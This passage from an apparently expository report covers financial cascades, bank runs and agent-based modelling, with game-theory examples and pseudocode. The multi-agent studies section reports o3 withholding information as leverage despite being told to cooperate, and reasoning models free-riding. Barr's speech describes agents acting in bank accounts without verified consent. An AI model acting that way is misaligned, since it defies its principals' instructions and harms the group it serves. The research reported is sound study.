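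The fall itself can cause that departure. Suppose three of the five market makers follow the same rule and stop quoting once the price is down 15 points. If the first fall is 8 points, the price drops 13.3 points in total and all five stay. If the first fall is 10 points, the next two rounds bring the total to 14 and then 15.6 points, and the three market makers leave. The agents then sell another 3.2 units, which the remaining two market makers can absorb only with a further fall of 1.6 points. That fall sets off sales of another 3.2 units, and the same fall repeats in each later round. A first fall only a quarter larger is therefore enough to keep the price from settling by itself.

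A real price cannot fall forever, because agents run out of shares to sell, investors from outside the loop see a bargain, or the exchange stops trading. The formula also leaves out time. If each round takes a day, outside buyers can arrive before the next one, even when the gain is high, but automated agents can complete many rounds before a pension fund manager notices the first.

The gain also grows as more agents follow selling rules. In Kohli's version, it is proportional to the share of the market those agents manage. If the gain were 0.2 when they managed 5 percent of the market, it would reach 1 at 25 percent, provided nothing else changed.

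### Whether cascades limit themselves

The calculation so far assumes that selling twice as much moves the price twice as far. In practice, the impact seems to grow more slowly. Kohli's model uses the square-root law from research on large orders, under which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Later sales then move the price less per unit than earlier ones, so the gain falls as the selling accumulates.

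To see the effect, suppose total sales of *Q* units lower the price by *k*√*Q* points, where a larger *k* means a thinner market. With a first fall of 10 points and sales of 2 units per point, the total fall *T* must satisfy

*T* = 10 + *k*√(2*T*).

The solution is 15.6 points when *k* is 1, 23.8 when it is 2 and 50 when it is 4. No value of *k* produces an endless fall, because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*.

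Kohli's simulations support the objection. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents themselves that was exceeded in only the worst 1 percent of periods. This fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. It rose steadily, with no sudden jump at any particular share. Kohli also built an index to forecast these losses, and it worked just as well without the loop gain. In that model, most of the harm apparently came from the size of the agents' simultaneous sales and not from repeated rounds of selling. But the model advances a day at a time and contains no individual market makers that can leave, so it is more relevant to savings apps than to a collapse within minutes.

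The objection weakens when *k* changes during the crash. In Kohli's formula, impact is proportional to current volatility, so the gain is higher in a turbulent market than in a calm one. If market makers withdrew, *k* would rise further. The jump in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model comes from lenders' margins, so it does not depend on impact being proportional to order size.

*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (Novotny, 2026) illustrates how such a threshold can look by simulating an order book with ordinary traders and herders, which buy after a rise and sell after a fall. When herders made up 90 percent of the agents and followed the trend at full strength, one side of the book was empty about a third of the time. This never happened when Novotny randomised the direction of the herders' orders. The book began to empty at 36 percent herders with the strongest herding and at 55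 percent with weaker herding. Beyond these points, the problem grew quickly but smoothly.

Novotny also tested whether feedback was responsible by giving the herders an equally strong outside signal that their trades could not affect. The book was then empty only about a seventh as often. Feedback made no such difference when the herders followed the balance of recent purchases and sales instead of the price, so the effect depends on which signal agents follow. Novotny notes that Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen found a true critical point in a simpler order-book model. Because the models give different results, it is safer to treat the threshold as a range in which small losses of depth become very damaging than as one exact number.

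### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case took less than an hour on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates to September 30, 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues quote this account at length.

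At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already volatile and liquidity thinning, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. Such a rule works well when high volume means many buyers, but volume also rises when short-term traders panic or trade with one another. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, trading grew from about 74,000 contracts between 2:30 and 2:35 to 248,000 between 2:40 and 2:45. At 9 percent, the program's target rose from about 6,600 contracts per five minutes to 22,300 while the price was falling.

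By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At first, fast traders and other short-term traders bought some of them, as did investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought futures and sold shares or index funds, which eased the selling pressure on futures by moving it to the share market. At 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders in the E-mini book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day.

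Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in the price. The fastest traders kept trading during the fall, and for them the relationship was statistically much the same as on the three days before. They bought a little, kept to their usual inventory limits and sold again. Shortly before the low, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped sharply. The smaller market makers changed their pattern, but held on to what they had bought until after trading had stopped.

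A market can run out of buyers even if its busiest traders behave as they always do. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, and the short-term traders had never held more than 6,000 between them. Kirilenko and colleagues had records only of completed trades, so they could not see how many offers traders cancelled. Their study is also not fully independent of the official report, which drew on an early version of it for its account of the E-mini.

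At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to provide liquidity. The timing is consistent with this explanation, and even a short pause interrupts the rounds of selling, but one event isn't enough to establish what would have happened without one.

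Individual shares fared worse. Many small investors had left orders to sell if a price fell far enough, and these orders reached the share market when few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its price before the drop.

People still disagree about the cause. CME Group rejected the idea that E-mini trading caused the crash, in a reply quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010). It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was selling. But the order was more than twelve times what all the short-term traders together would hold, and that comparison matters more for this kind of failure. Short-term traders can greatly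 increase volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, but the market can't absorb a large order unless someone is willing to keep the contracts.

Other accounts put less weight on the single order. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit", since sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the order arrived. Among the rival studies that Kirilenko and colleagues list, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. The market data firm Nanex argued that the large seller never sent orders demanding immediate sale, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders did.

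Much of this disagreement is about whether to blame the first fall or the conditions that enlarged it. In the formula, the large order belongs mainly to *F*, while the thin book and the limits on inventory belong to *g*. The same order might have done little harm on a calmer day, and conditions that day might have made another trigger just as harmful. Studying *g* is more useful for judging a population of agents, because nobody can list every possible first shock.

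### Portfolio insurance in 1987 and quantitative funds in 2007

The crash of October 19, 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day, is the classic case of a shared selling rule. The rule was portfolio insurance, which was meant to keep a portfolio above a guaranteed minimum. Under a typical formula, the client holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the cushion, which is the portfolio's value minus the guaranteed minimum. With a portfolio of $100, a minimum of $80 and a multiple of 3, the client owns $60 in shares. If prices fall 10 percent, the shares are worth $54, the portfolio is worth $94 and the cushion is $14. The client should now own only $42 in shares, so the program sells $12 worth.

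Kohli reports that $60–90 billion of shares were under formulas of this kind in October 1987 and that a few institutions did much of the selling. If all the formulas had used a multiple of 3, a 10 percent fall would have required sales of $12–18 billion. Each client had a good reason to buy the protection, but it depended on selling at close to the last price, which the clients could not all do at once.

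Secrecy may have made this worse. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite work by Gennotte and Leland in which a market becomes fragile because other traders do not know how much portfolio insurers are trading. Investors who don't know that a formula is behind the sales may take the low price as a sign of bad news and stay away, when they could otherwise have treated it as a bargain. Margins also rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per futures contract, but mostly in the days after the crash, so the increase helps explain why liquidity stayed poor, not why prices fell on October 19.

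In August 2007, a number of funds that chose shares by quantitative rules held similar positions and reduced them at the same time. When one fund sold to cut its borrowing, the others lost money on the same shares, which could force them to sell as well. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the episode as a case where prices depended more on traders' access to funding than on news about the companies.

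Such an episode can cause severe losses while the market index barely moves. Funds of this type usually own some shares and bet against others by borrowing and selling them, so a fund that closes its positions sells the first group and buys back the second. Kohli's simulations show a similar split. Agents with the same opinions crowded into and out of particular shares, while automatic loss and volatility rules drove selling across the whole market. An analyst should therefore estimate the loop gain for the agents' shared positions as well as for the overall market.

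## Tracing how coordination breaks down

Unlike a cascade of selling, which starts only after a price falls, a run on a bank or a fund can start simply because agents expect one. An agent that expects enough others to withdraw their money does best to withdraw its own, and when many agents reason this way, they cause the run they expected.

### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard explanation of bank runs in 1983. *Bank Run Exposure in a Paycheck-to-Paycheck Economy with Loss-Averse Depositors* (2026) calls their paper arguably the most influential on the subject. Their model has three dates. Some customers turn out to need their money at the middle date, while the rest can wait until the last. Anyone may withdraw a fixed amount at the middle date, but the bank has put the money into investments that pay well only if it holds them until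 the last date.

Suppose 100 customers each deposit $100 in a bank, which invests the money. Every $100 invested returns $140 at the last date, but only $100 if the bank sells the investment early. The bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws at the middle date, and 25 customers need to do so. To pay them, it sells investments worth $2,750. The remaining $7,250 grows to $10,150, so each of the 75 customers who wait gets about $135.

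If all 100 customers ask for their money at the middle date, the bank can raise only $10,000. It pays 90 customers in full, gives the next one $100 and gives the last nine nothing. A patient customer who expects this does better to withdraw before the others. This run and the outcome in which patient customers wait are both Nash equilibria, and the bank's investments are equally good in both.

### Ten agents in one fund

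A smaller game shows more clearly how each agent's choice affects the others. Ten agents with different principals each hold one share in a fund. An agent that leaves gets 100. An agent that stays gets 110 if at most four of the other nine leave, and 50 otherwise, because the fund then has to sell its assets cheaply. The group gets 1,100 if all ten stay and 1,000 if all ten leave, and both outcomes are equilibria.

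If an agent believes that at most four others will leave with probability *p*, staying pays 110*p* + 50(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than the 100 it would get by leaving only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. An agent that is 80 percent sure the fund will survive therefore leaves.

The table compares what staying gains, relative to leaving, for the agent itself and for all ten agents together.

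| Others who leave | Agent's own gain from staying | Group's gain from the agent staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 310 |
| 5 to 9 | −50 | −50 |

When four others have left, the fifth agent loses 10 by leaving. Its departure also pushes the fund past its limit, so the five agents still in the fund get 50 each instead of 110. Those five lose 300 in total, and the group as a whole loses 310.

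Agents with a shared objective would count the whole 310, so they would stay despite a much higher risk of others leaving. Suppose an agent estimates that each of the other nine will leave independently with the same probability. It stays when that probability is below about 35 percent if it counts only its own payoff, or below about 64 percent if it counts the group's total.

But ten agents that want exactly the same thing can still end up in the bad equilibrium, where they all leave because each expects the others to. If the other nine are leaving, an agent that stays gets 50 instead of 100 and helps nobody, so the total falls from 1,000 to 950.

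A run can therefore have two causes, which call for different remedies. Agents may ignore the harm they do to others, or they may expect the worst of one another, which would be a problem even if they shared an objective. An experimenter can separate the two by testing the same agents twice, once with separate payoffs and once with the group's total as every agent's payoff. If runs stop when the payoff is shared, divergent objectives were responsible. If they continue, the agents either have pessimistic expectations or do not understand the game.

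### How small private doubts select the run

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not predict which equilibrium will occur, but the theory of global games often does. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the theory in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed it for currency crises and bank runs. It assumes each agent has a slightly different estimate of how strong the bank or fund is.

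Suppose that, in the ten-agent example, an agent that stays in a surviving fund receives *r* instead of a fixed 110. Each agent sees *r* with a private error of at most 1. If *r* is below 100, leaving is better whatever the others do. Suppose also that a fund with *r* above 200 can pay in full however many agents leave, so agents that see such a figure stay.

An agent that sees 100.5 would gain about half a point by staying if the fund survives. But several others may have seen less than 100 and be about to leave, and if five of them do, it loses 50 by staying, so it leaves. An agent that sees 101 has to allow for agents that leave at 100.5, so it leaves too, and the same reasoning applies to agents with higher estimates. A similar chain starts at 200 and works down, with each agent staying because those with slightly higher estimates will stay.

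The two chains meet at the value of *r* where an agent is indifferent. Such an agent doesn't know how its estimate ranks among the ten. It may equally well be the lowest, the highest or anything in between, and the agents with lower estimates are the ones that leave. Every number of departures from zero to nine is therefore equally likely. The fund survives in five of these ten cases, so

0.5*r* + 0.5 × 50 = 100, which gives *r* = 150.

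Agents withdraw from any fund that pays less than 150. If the fund pays 110, they all leave, even though every agent's estimate lies between 109 and 111 and each one therefore knows that they would all do better by staying.

For agents that share an objective, the same calculation uses the group's gains. With a return of *r*, staying gains the group *r* − 100 when up to three others leave and 6*r* − 350 when four leave, and it loses the group 50 when more leave. The average over the ten equally likely cases is *r* − 100, so these agents stay in any fund that pays more than 100. In this theory, every fund that pays between 100 and 150 fails when the agents' objectives diverge and survives when they share one.

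The potential function gives the same answer. If the ten agents leave one at a time, the first five lose 10 each and the last five gain 50 each, so the potential is 200 higher when all have left. If the agents share an objective, the potential is the group's total, which is 100 higher when all stay.

Real agents may not fit this theory. It assumes that they follow a long chain of reasoning to its end, but agents that have learned to leave may keep leaving even after someone gives them a shared objective. The prediction also depends on private information. If all agents rely mainly on one precise public report, each knows roughly what the others have seen, and both equilibria are possible again. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news may be in this position, and the outcome then depends on how that model tends to interpret bad news.

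### Language models in simulated runs

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested language models as bank depositors. One bank had fifteen depositors and lasted up to twelve rounds. In each round, every depositor stated how likely it was to withdraw, and a program used that probability to choose at random whether it did. Depositors saw their own account and the bank's totals from the round before, but could not communicate. The bank paid withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed.

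The experiment tested seven models in five episodes each, with the same model playing every depositor in an episode. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 episodes, or 77 percent. It failed every time with four of the models and never with DeepSeek's.

In a second setting, eight lenders decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a company. The company defaulted in 29 of 35 episodes, usually before its first investments had paid out. DeepSeek's model had a perfect record with the bank but failed in all five of its episodes with the company. A population that passes a test in one kind of institution may fail in another.

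The third setting was a crowdfunding campaign, and only 8 of 35 episodes failed. Backers of a project that didn't launch got their money back, so they had much less to lose if others hesitated. The same models did far better here, which suggests that the payoffs were a large part of why they failed in the other settings.

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make promises that the simulation enforced. In one version, the bank, company or project founder offered to pay agents that committed. In another, it asked for commitments without offering payment, and agents could withdraw with one round's notice. In the last, the depositors, lenders or backers formed their own coalition. The table gives the number of successful episodes out of 35.

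| Setting | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Company loans | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Most of the bank failures disappeared once depositors could commit early, even though each agent kept its own payoff in every version. Pessimistic expectations must therefore have caused many of the failures. Paying for promises worked less well for the bank, partly because the payments added to what it owed. When agents committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, 82 percent of episodes succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they committed at most 10 percent. Some of that gap may exist because agents inclined to stay are also more willing to commit.

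The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from divergent objectives, because no version gave the depositors a common payoff. The researchers also chose finances that made failure a real possibility, so 77 percent is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. Even with more favourable finances, though, only 3 of 20 banks survived without promises.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) simulated the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), using language models as depositors who influenced one another through social networks. Of the uninsured depositors, 81.3 percent withdrew. For SVB, Diamond and Dybvig's model allows withdrawals of either 24 percent or 100 percent, and Morris and Shin's predicts more than 99 percent. Of the insured depositors, 34.5 percent also withdrew, though insurance left them little reason to fear a run. Some of the language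 models were probably reacting to alarming messages rather than to what they stood to lose.

### Using up a shared resource

Agents can also fail together slowly, by taking more from a shared resource than it can replace. The GovSim study by Piatti and colleagues made this a standard test for language models in 2024, and most of its groups failed to preserve the resource. The models it used are long out of date, and the study did not settle whether self-interested agents could have done better.

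*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question with four electricity users, each run by a copy of the same model. Each had a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and could store energy, cut its consumption, add to a shared reserve or draw on it. The reserve refilled fastest at a middle level, much as a fish stock does. The agents' only instruction was to keep their own supply going, and they could not communicate.

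All three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, kept the reserve healthy as long as total demand did not exceed its fastest rate of refill. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, they did not cut back enough. Over the first twelve rounds, they requested an average of 1.21 times as much as the reserve could replace. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and shortages and damage to the storage followed.

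The researchers then calculated two ideal strategies, one that maximised the value of the whole group's supply and one in which each user maximised only the value of its own. Both strategies preserved the reserve when supply in the next round was valued at 95 percent of current supply. The models' behaviour looked more like that of selfish users who cared much less about the future.

This comparison nearly provides the control that the bank experiment lacked. Divergent objectives alone did not make depletion inevitable, because agents pursuing their own long-term interest would have preserved the reserve. The agents harmed their own later supply as well as their neighbours'. But the group-minded strategy was calculated, not produced by language models with a shared payoff, and such models might have been just as short-sighted. Two of the three models are also small, cheap versions, and stronger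 ones may plan further ahead.

### When agents are told to share a goal

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed nearly every reason for conflict. They told ten agents to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. Each agent had tasks that required pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. A simple program completed 204 tasks in twenty rounds by requesting what it needed, sending what others requested and submitting finished tasks.

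Language models managed between 6 and 79 percent of the 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. To find out why, the researchers had a program take over one side of the exchange at a time. The table shows output as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Normal play | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
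| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every version, so it was probably not capable enough. But o3 did almost perfectly when a program answered the requests, so it was capable of doing its own tasks but had trouble sharing information. About 39 percent of its written thoughts involved withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Nobody had asked it to bargain, and it gained nothing by withholding information. When the researchers added a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent, its output nearly tripled.

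The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In normal play it answered 95 percent of requests, but its output fell by two thirds when the program made the requests. The large number of automatic messages may itself have made the task harder, so a low score in that column does not always indicate unwillingness.

Yadav and colleagues gave the agents a shared goal only through instructions. Each agent still earned its own revenue, and a public board displayed everyone's earnings. Judging by its choices, o3 was not trying to maximize the group's total. The models all date from 2025, so the scores may be outdated, but the method of replacing one side of an exchange with a reliable program would work with any newer model.

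Better reasoning can also make a group worse off when selfishness does benefit the individual agent. In a public-goods game, each player can keep its money or put it into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by holding back. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models trained to reason before answering became free-riders in such games. Unlike o3's bargaining, free-riding raises the agent's own payoff, and making the agent more capable would not fix it.

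Agents that cooperate well may be doing so out of habit, regardless of the risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game that can reveal this. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, they lose all their savings with probability *p*. Players who each give 2 per round reach the target and keep 20, while if nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Contributing together is therefore better only if *p* is above one half. A model that contributes as much when *p* is 10 percent as when it is 90 percent is not responding to the risk, so its cooperation in a mild test is little evidence of how it would behave in a severe one.

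### Could agents speed up a run on deposits?

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on November 16, 2026 that AI agents acting for bank customers could produce "runs that unfold in minutes", too quickly for banks to raise cash or for regulators to step in (*Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at once and move the money without waiting for its owner. Charles (2026) quotes the main passage in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

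In the same speech, Barr warned that traders' reliance on a few similar models could make them react alike, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The same concern applies equally to agents that manage deposits.

There is little direct evidence for such runs. Barr reported that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts and could not verify the customers' consent. This shows that agents already reach deposit accounts, but not that they withdraw together. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) notes that 87 percent of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk. But the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI earnings, so the figure does not support the warning about runs.

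The case for it rests more on past bank runs and on simulations. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, without AI agents. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, depositors brought down most of the banks, but unlike real customers, they all paid attention in every round.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositor inertia make such runs unlikely for now. In the ten-agent fund, inertia can determine whether a run is possible. Suppose five of the ten owners never look at their accounts. Each of the other five agents can then rule out more than four other departures, so staying is its best choice whatever the others do, and a run cannot start. If one of the inattentive owners hands an account to an attentive agent, each of the six active agents may face five other departures,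 and a run becomes possible again.

Deposit insurance protects a bank less against agents than against frightened people, because an insured customer's agent may still move the money for a slightly higher interest rate. To judge how close a bank is to danger, an analyst would need to know what share of its deposits agents can move without asking the customer. Banks that cannot verify the agents they find in their customers' accounts will struggle to measure that share.

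## Building an agent-based model

An agent-based model simulates individual agents and their interactions and records what the whole population does. Some of the agents may represent human traders. Such a model takes much longer to build and check than a formula, so it makes sense to see first how much a formula can explain.

### When simulation is worth the cost

Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, give a price formula from work by Lux and Marchesi. In simplified form and without random noise, it is

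next price change = *a* × (value − price) + *b* × (last price change).

Here *a* is the pull of value traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate of what the asset is worth and sell when it is above. *b* is the push of trend followers, who trade in the direction the price last moved. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, a fall of 10 points grows to 14.6 before the price turns. Small disturbances die out if *b* is below 1 and *a* is below 2 + 2*b*. The first condition is the same as the earlier condition on loop gain, since *b* is the further fall that trend followers cause for each point of the last fall. If *a* is above 2 + 2*b*, value traders overcorrect and the price swings ever more widely.

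The formula gives a clearer answer than any simulation could, but it treats all trend followers as one, so it can't show what happens if a few of them hold most of the shares. It also keeps *b* constant, while a real market maker buys normally until it reaches its cap and then stops. The formula assumes everyone acts once per step, although some real traders act thousands of times before others look at a screen. Methods that solve for an equilibrium describe where agents settle, but most of the damage in a crash happens before then. In *Using Agent-Based Models for Analyzing Threats to Financial Stability*, Bookstaber similarly criticises existing models for leaving out differences between firms and changes in their behaviour during a crisis.

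Simulation is worth the effort when at least one of these omissions could determine the outcome. It cannot make up for missing facts, though. If nobody knows the agents' loss limits, a simulation only shows what would happen if a guess about them were right.

### Which agents to include

The simplest agents, which researchers call "zero-intelligence" agents, draw the time, size and price of each order at random from distributions that match real trading data. Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) chose them for *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future* because they make causes easiest to identify. If the simulated market crashes, no assumed strategy or learning method can be responsible. But independent random agents have no reason to sell together, so a model of a run needs additional rules.

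Many real trading programs follow fixed rules, such as selling after a 5 percent loss, and rule-based agents are well suited to modelling them. But the modeller has to know or guess the rule, and the rule stays the same however much the market changes.

Learning agents can adapt to a new safeguard or find a strategy that the modeller never thought of. But Hayes and colleagues object that a different learning algorithm might produce a different market, making it hard to tell whether the learning or the interaction caused a result. The extra complexity may also bring little benefit. Choi and Choi cite a large economic model in which learning agents ended up with fairly simple rules.

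Language-model agents are the natural choice if the real agents run on language models, because nobody can write down in advance the rule those agents follow. They are also the hardest to work with. According to Choi and Choi, they can give different answers to the same input, invent events that did not happen in the simulation and react strongly to the wording of a prompt. They also cost so much to run that populations stay small. Choi and Choi suggest using them only for the key decision-makers, with simple rules for everyone else, and comparing the results with a fully rule-based version.

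The number of agents of each type matters as much as the type. If one simulated trend follower represents a thousand real ones, all thousand act in the same second, which builds perfectly correlated behaviour into the model.

### Objectives and limits

Agents that serve different principals need separate cash, shares and loss limits. If a modeller pools the agents' accounts, they share every loss, and the model may not show the conflict the modeller meant to study.

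A limit can bind gradually or all at once. In *An Agent-based Model for Crisis Liquidity Dynamics* (Bookstaber and Paddrik, 2015), market makers offer to buy less as their holdings approach a cap. If the cap is 120 contracts and the normal offer is 12, a market maker that holds 60 offers to buy 6, and one that holds 110 offers to buy 1. With a hard limit, it would keep offering to buy 12 until it was almost at the cap, then stop. The gradual version gives some warning, because the order book thins before it empties. Modellers should use whichever version the real agents follow, since the choice affects how sudden a failure looks.

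### Trades, timing and information

A price-impact formula, such as "each 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 0.1 percent", is quick to run and easy to explain. It suits slow settings, such as one where savings agents adjust portfolios once a day. But the modeller assumes the market's depth, so buyers can vanish only if the modeller changes that number. In a full order book, depth comes from the agents' own offers and falls when they cancel them. Choi and Choi recommend simple price rules for broad price movements and an order book for flash crashes. A model of a bank run needs neither, but it needs the queue of withdrawals and the order in which the bank sells its assets.

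The timing rule can decide whether anyone can stop a cascade. Suppose five agents have loss limits at $95, $94, $93, $92 and $91, and each sale lowers the price by a dollar. A shock takes the price to $95. If each agent sees the new price immediately, all five can sell within the same second and the price ends at $90. If agents see only the previous second's price, the same sales take five seconds, and a value trader that acts every three seconds has a chance to buy before they finish. The modeller therefore has to set how often each agent acts and how old its information is.

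What agents can see besides the price also matters. In the Bank of England model described below, market makers respond to incoming orders but not to one another's offers, which keeps the calculation manageable. Withdrawal therefore can't spread by one market maker cancelling its offers because it sees a rival leave. In other models, agents influence one another through networks, such as loans between banks or messages on social media.

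### What counts as failure

Modellers should define failure before the first run, because afterwards it is easy to choose a definition that fits the results. In the Bank of England model, a "flash episode" is a price move of a set number of standard deviations that reverses within a minute. The paper describing the model calls this definition arbitrary. The definition would also miss the worst case, a collapse from which the market does not recover.

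*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (Novotny, 2026) instead measures the share of time that one side of the order book is empty. This directly captures the disappearance of buyers, but it also counts moments without sellers, and in that model the price was as likely to drift up as down. A definition based on harm to a client avoids both problems. For example, the market could count as failing if a client who wants to sell 1,000 shares cannot get a price within 2 percent of the price a minute earlier.

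### One second of a small market

The following pseudocode has four types of agent, trading one share through an order book. An outsider's large sale provides the shock.

```
each second t:
    value = value + news[t]
    if t == shock_time: outsider sells shock_size

    active = agents whose draw[agent, t] is below their speed
    put active in random order, using order_draw[agent, t]

    for each agent in active:
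        seen = price[t - delay]              # delay is at least 1

        market maker:
            cancel own old offers
            centre = seen - lean * holding
            half = max(smallest_half_spread, k * recent_volatility)
            offer to buy  min(size, cap - holding) at centre - half
            offer to sell min(size, cap + holding) at centre + half

        value trader:
            gap = value + own_error - seen
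            if gap > margin:  buy strength * gap, up to own cash
            if gap < -margin: sell strength * (-gap), up to own shares

        trend follower:
            change = seen - price[t - delay - window]
            order = strength * change
            keep order between -(cap + holding) and (cap - holding)
            buy if order > 0, sell if order < 0

        loss-limited seller:
            if shares > 0 and seen <= limit: sell all shares

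    price[t] = midpoint of best offers, or last trade if a side is empty
    record price, last trade, depth, and everyone's cash and shares
```

Any unmatched part of an order lapses, so a loss-limited seller that sells only half its shares tries again the next time it acts. An agent's speed is the chance that it acts in a given second, so an agent with a speed of 0.1 acts every ten seconds on average. The "lean" makes a market maker with a large holding lower its prices, which discourages sellers and attracts buyers.

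Each random draw has two labels, the agent and the second in which the draw occurs, so adding an agent doesn't change the other draws. Many programs instead take all their random numbers from a single list. An extra agent then uses numbers that would have gone to others, so even the news changes, and comparing the two runs no longer isolates that agent's effect.

ABIDES, an open-source simulator that David Byrd, Maria Hybinette and Tucker Hybinette Balch released in 2019, includes an exchange, so an analyst doesn't have to write one from scratch. Users can set how long each agent takes to decide and how long its messages take to arrive. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* describes a simulator in which language-model agents act as investors that have beliefs, receive social signals and trade.

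### A first experiment

A good first experiment changes only the proportion of one type of agent. Adding loss-limited sellers to the market would also add shares and money, which could affect the result. A cleaner design starts with 100 holders who own 100 shares each and do nothing, then gives a loss limit to 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 of them. The holders who have a limit in the run with 10 limited holders should keep the same limit in the run with 20.

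A rough calculation before running the model gives the analyst something to compare with the output. Suppose five market makers start with no shares and can each hold 500, so they can absorb 2,500. The outsider sells 1,000, and ten trend followers can each short 50. That leaves room for 1,000 more, which is what ten holders would sell. The market should come under severe strain when about 10 percent of holders have reached their limits, unless value traders buy in time. If the simulated market easily absorbs the sales when 50 percent of holders have reached their limits, either the value traders are buying more than expected or the code has an error.

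Each of the six settings should run with the same 20 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine all the draws, both with and without the shock. That makes 240 runs. Because the news and the agents' chances to act are the same within a seed, the analyst can compare the settings seed by seed. Three measurements are enough at first:

- Depth is the number of shares that others offer to buy within 1 percent of the price just before the shock. The lowest value matters most, since an average over the day would hide a few empty seconds.
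- The largest fall runs from the price just before the shock to the lowest price at which a trade took place.
- Recovery time lasts until the price is back near the current value, and depth is back to 90 percent of normal, for a full minute. If this doesn't happen before the run ends, the result is "not recovered" and not the length of the run.

A larger fall with more loss limits would not by itself prove that sales triggered further sales, since more selling lowers the price anyway. Novotny added a control with the same volume of sales but no feedback. In a market where offers followed the current price, a spiral of forced sales left one side of the order book empty 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a steady sale of the same volume. In the experiment here, the analyst could have the holders sell as many shares as before, but on a fixed schedule that ignores the price.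 Any extra fall in the original run would then come from the holders' reactions to the price.

### Three earlier models

Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, wanted to know whether mostly random agents could reproduce the E-mini market and whether the suspected cause of the 2010 Flash Crash would make that market crash. Hayes and colleagues, largely the same team, describe its six types of trader in a companion paper:

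| Type | Traders | Average time between orders | Most contracts held | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,880 | 2 hours | 30 | 1% |
| Long-term buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | No limit | 9% |
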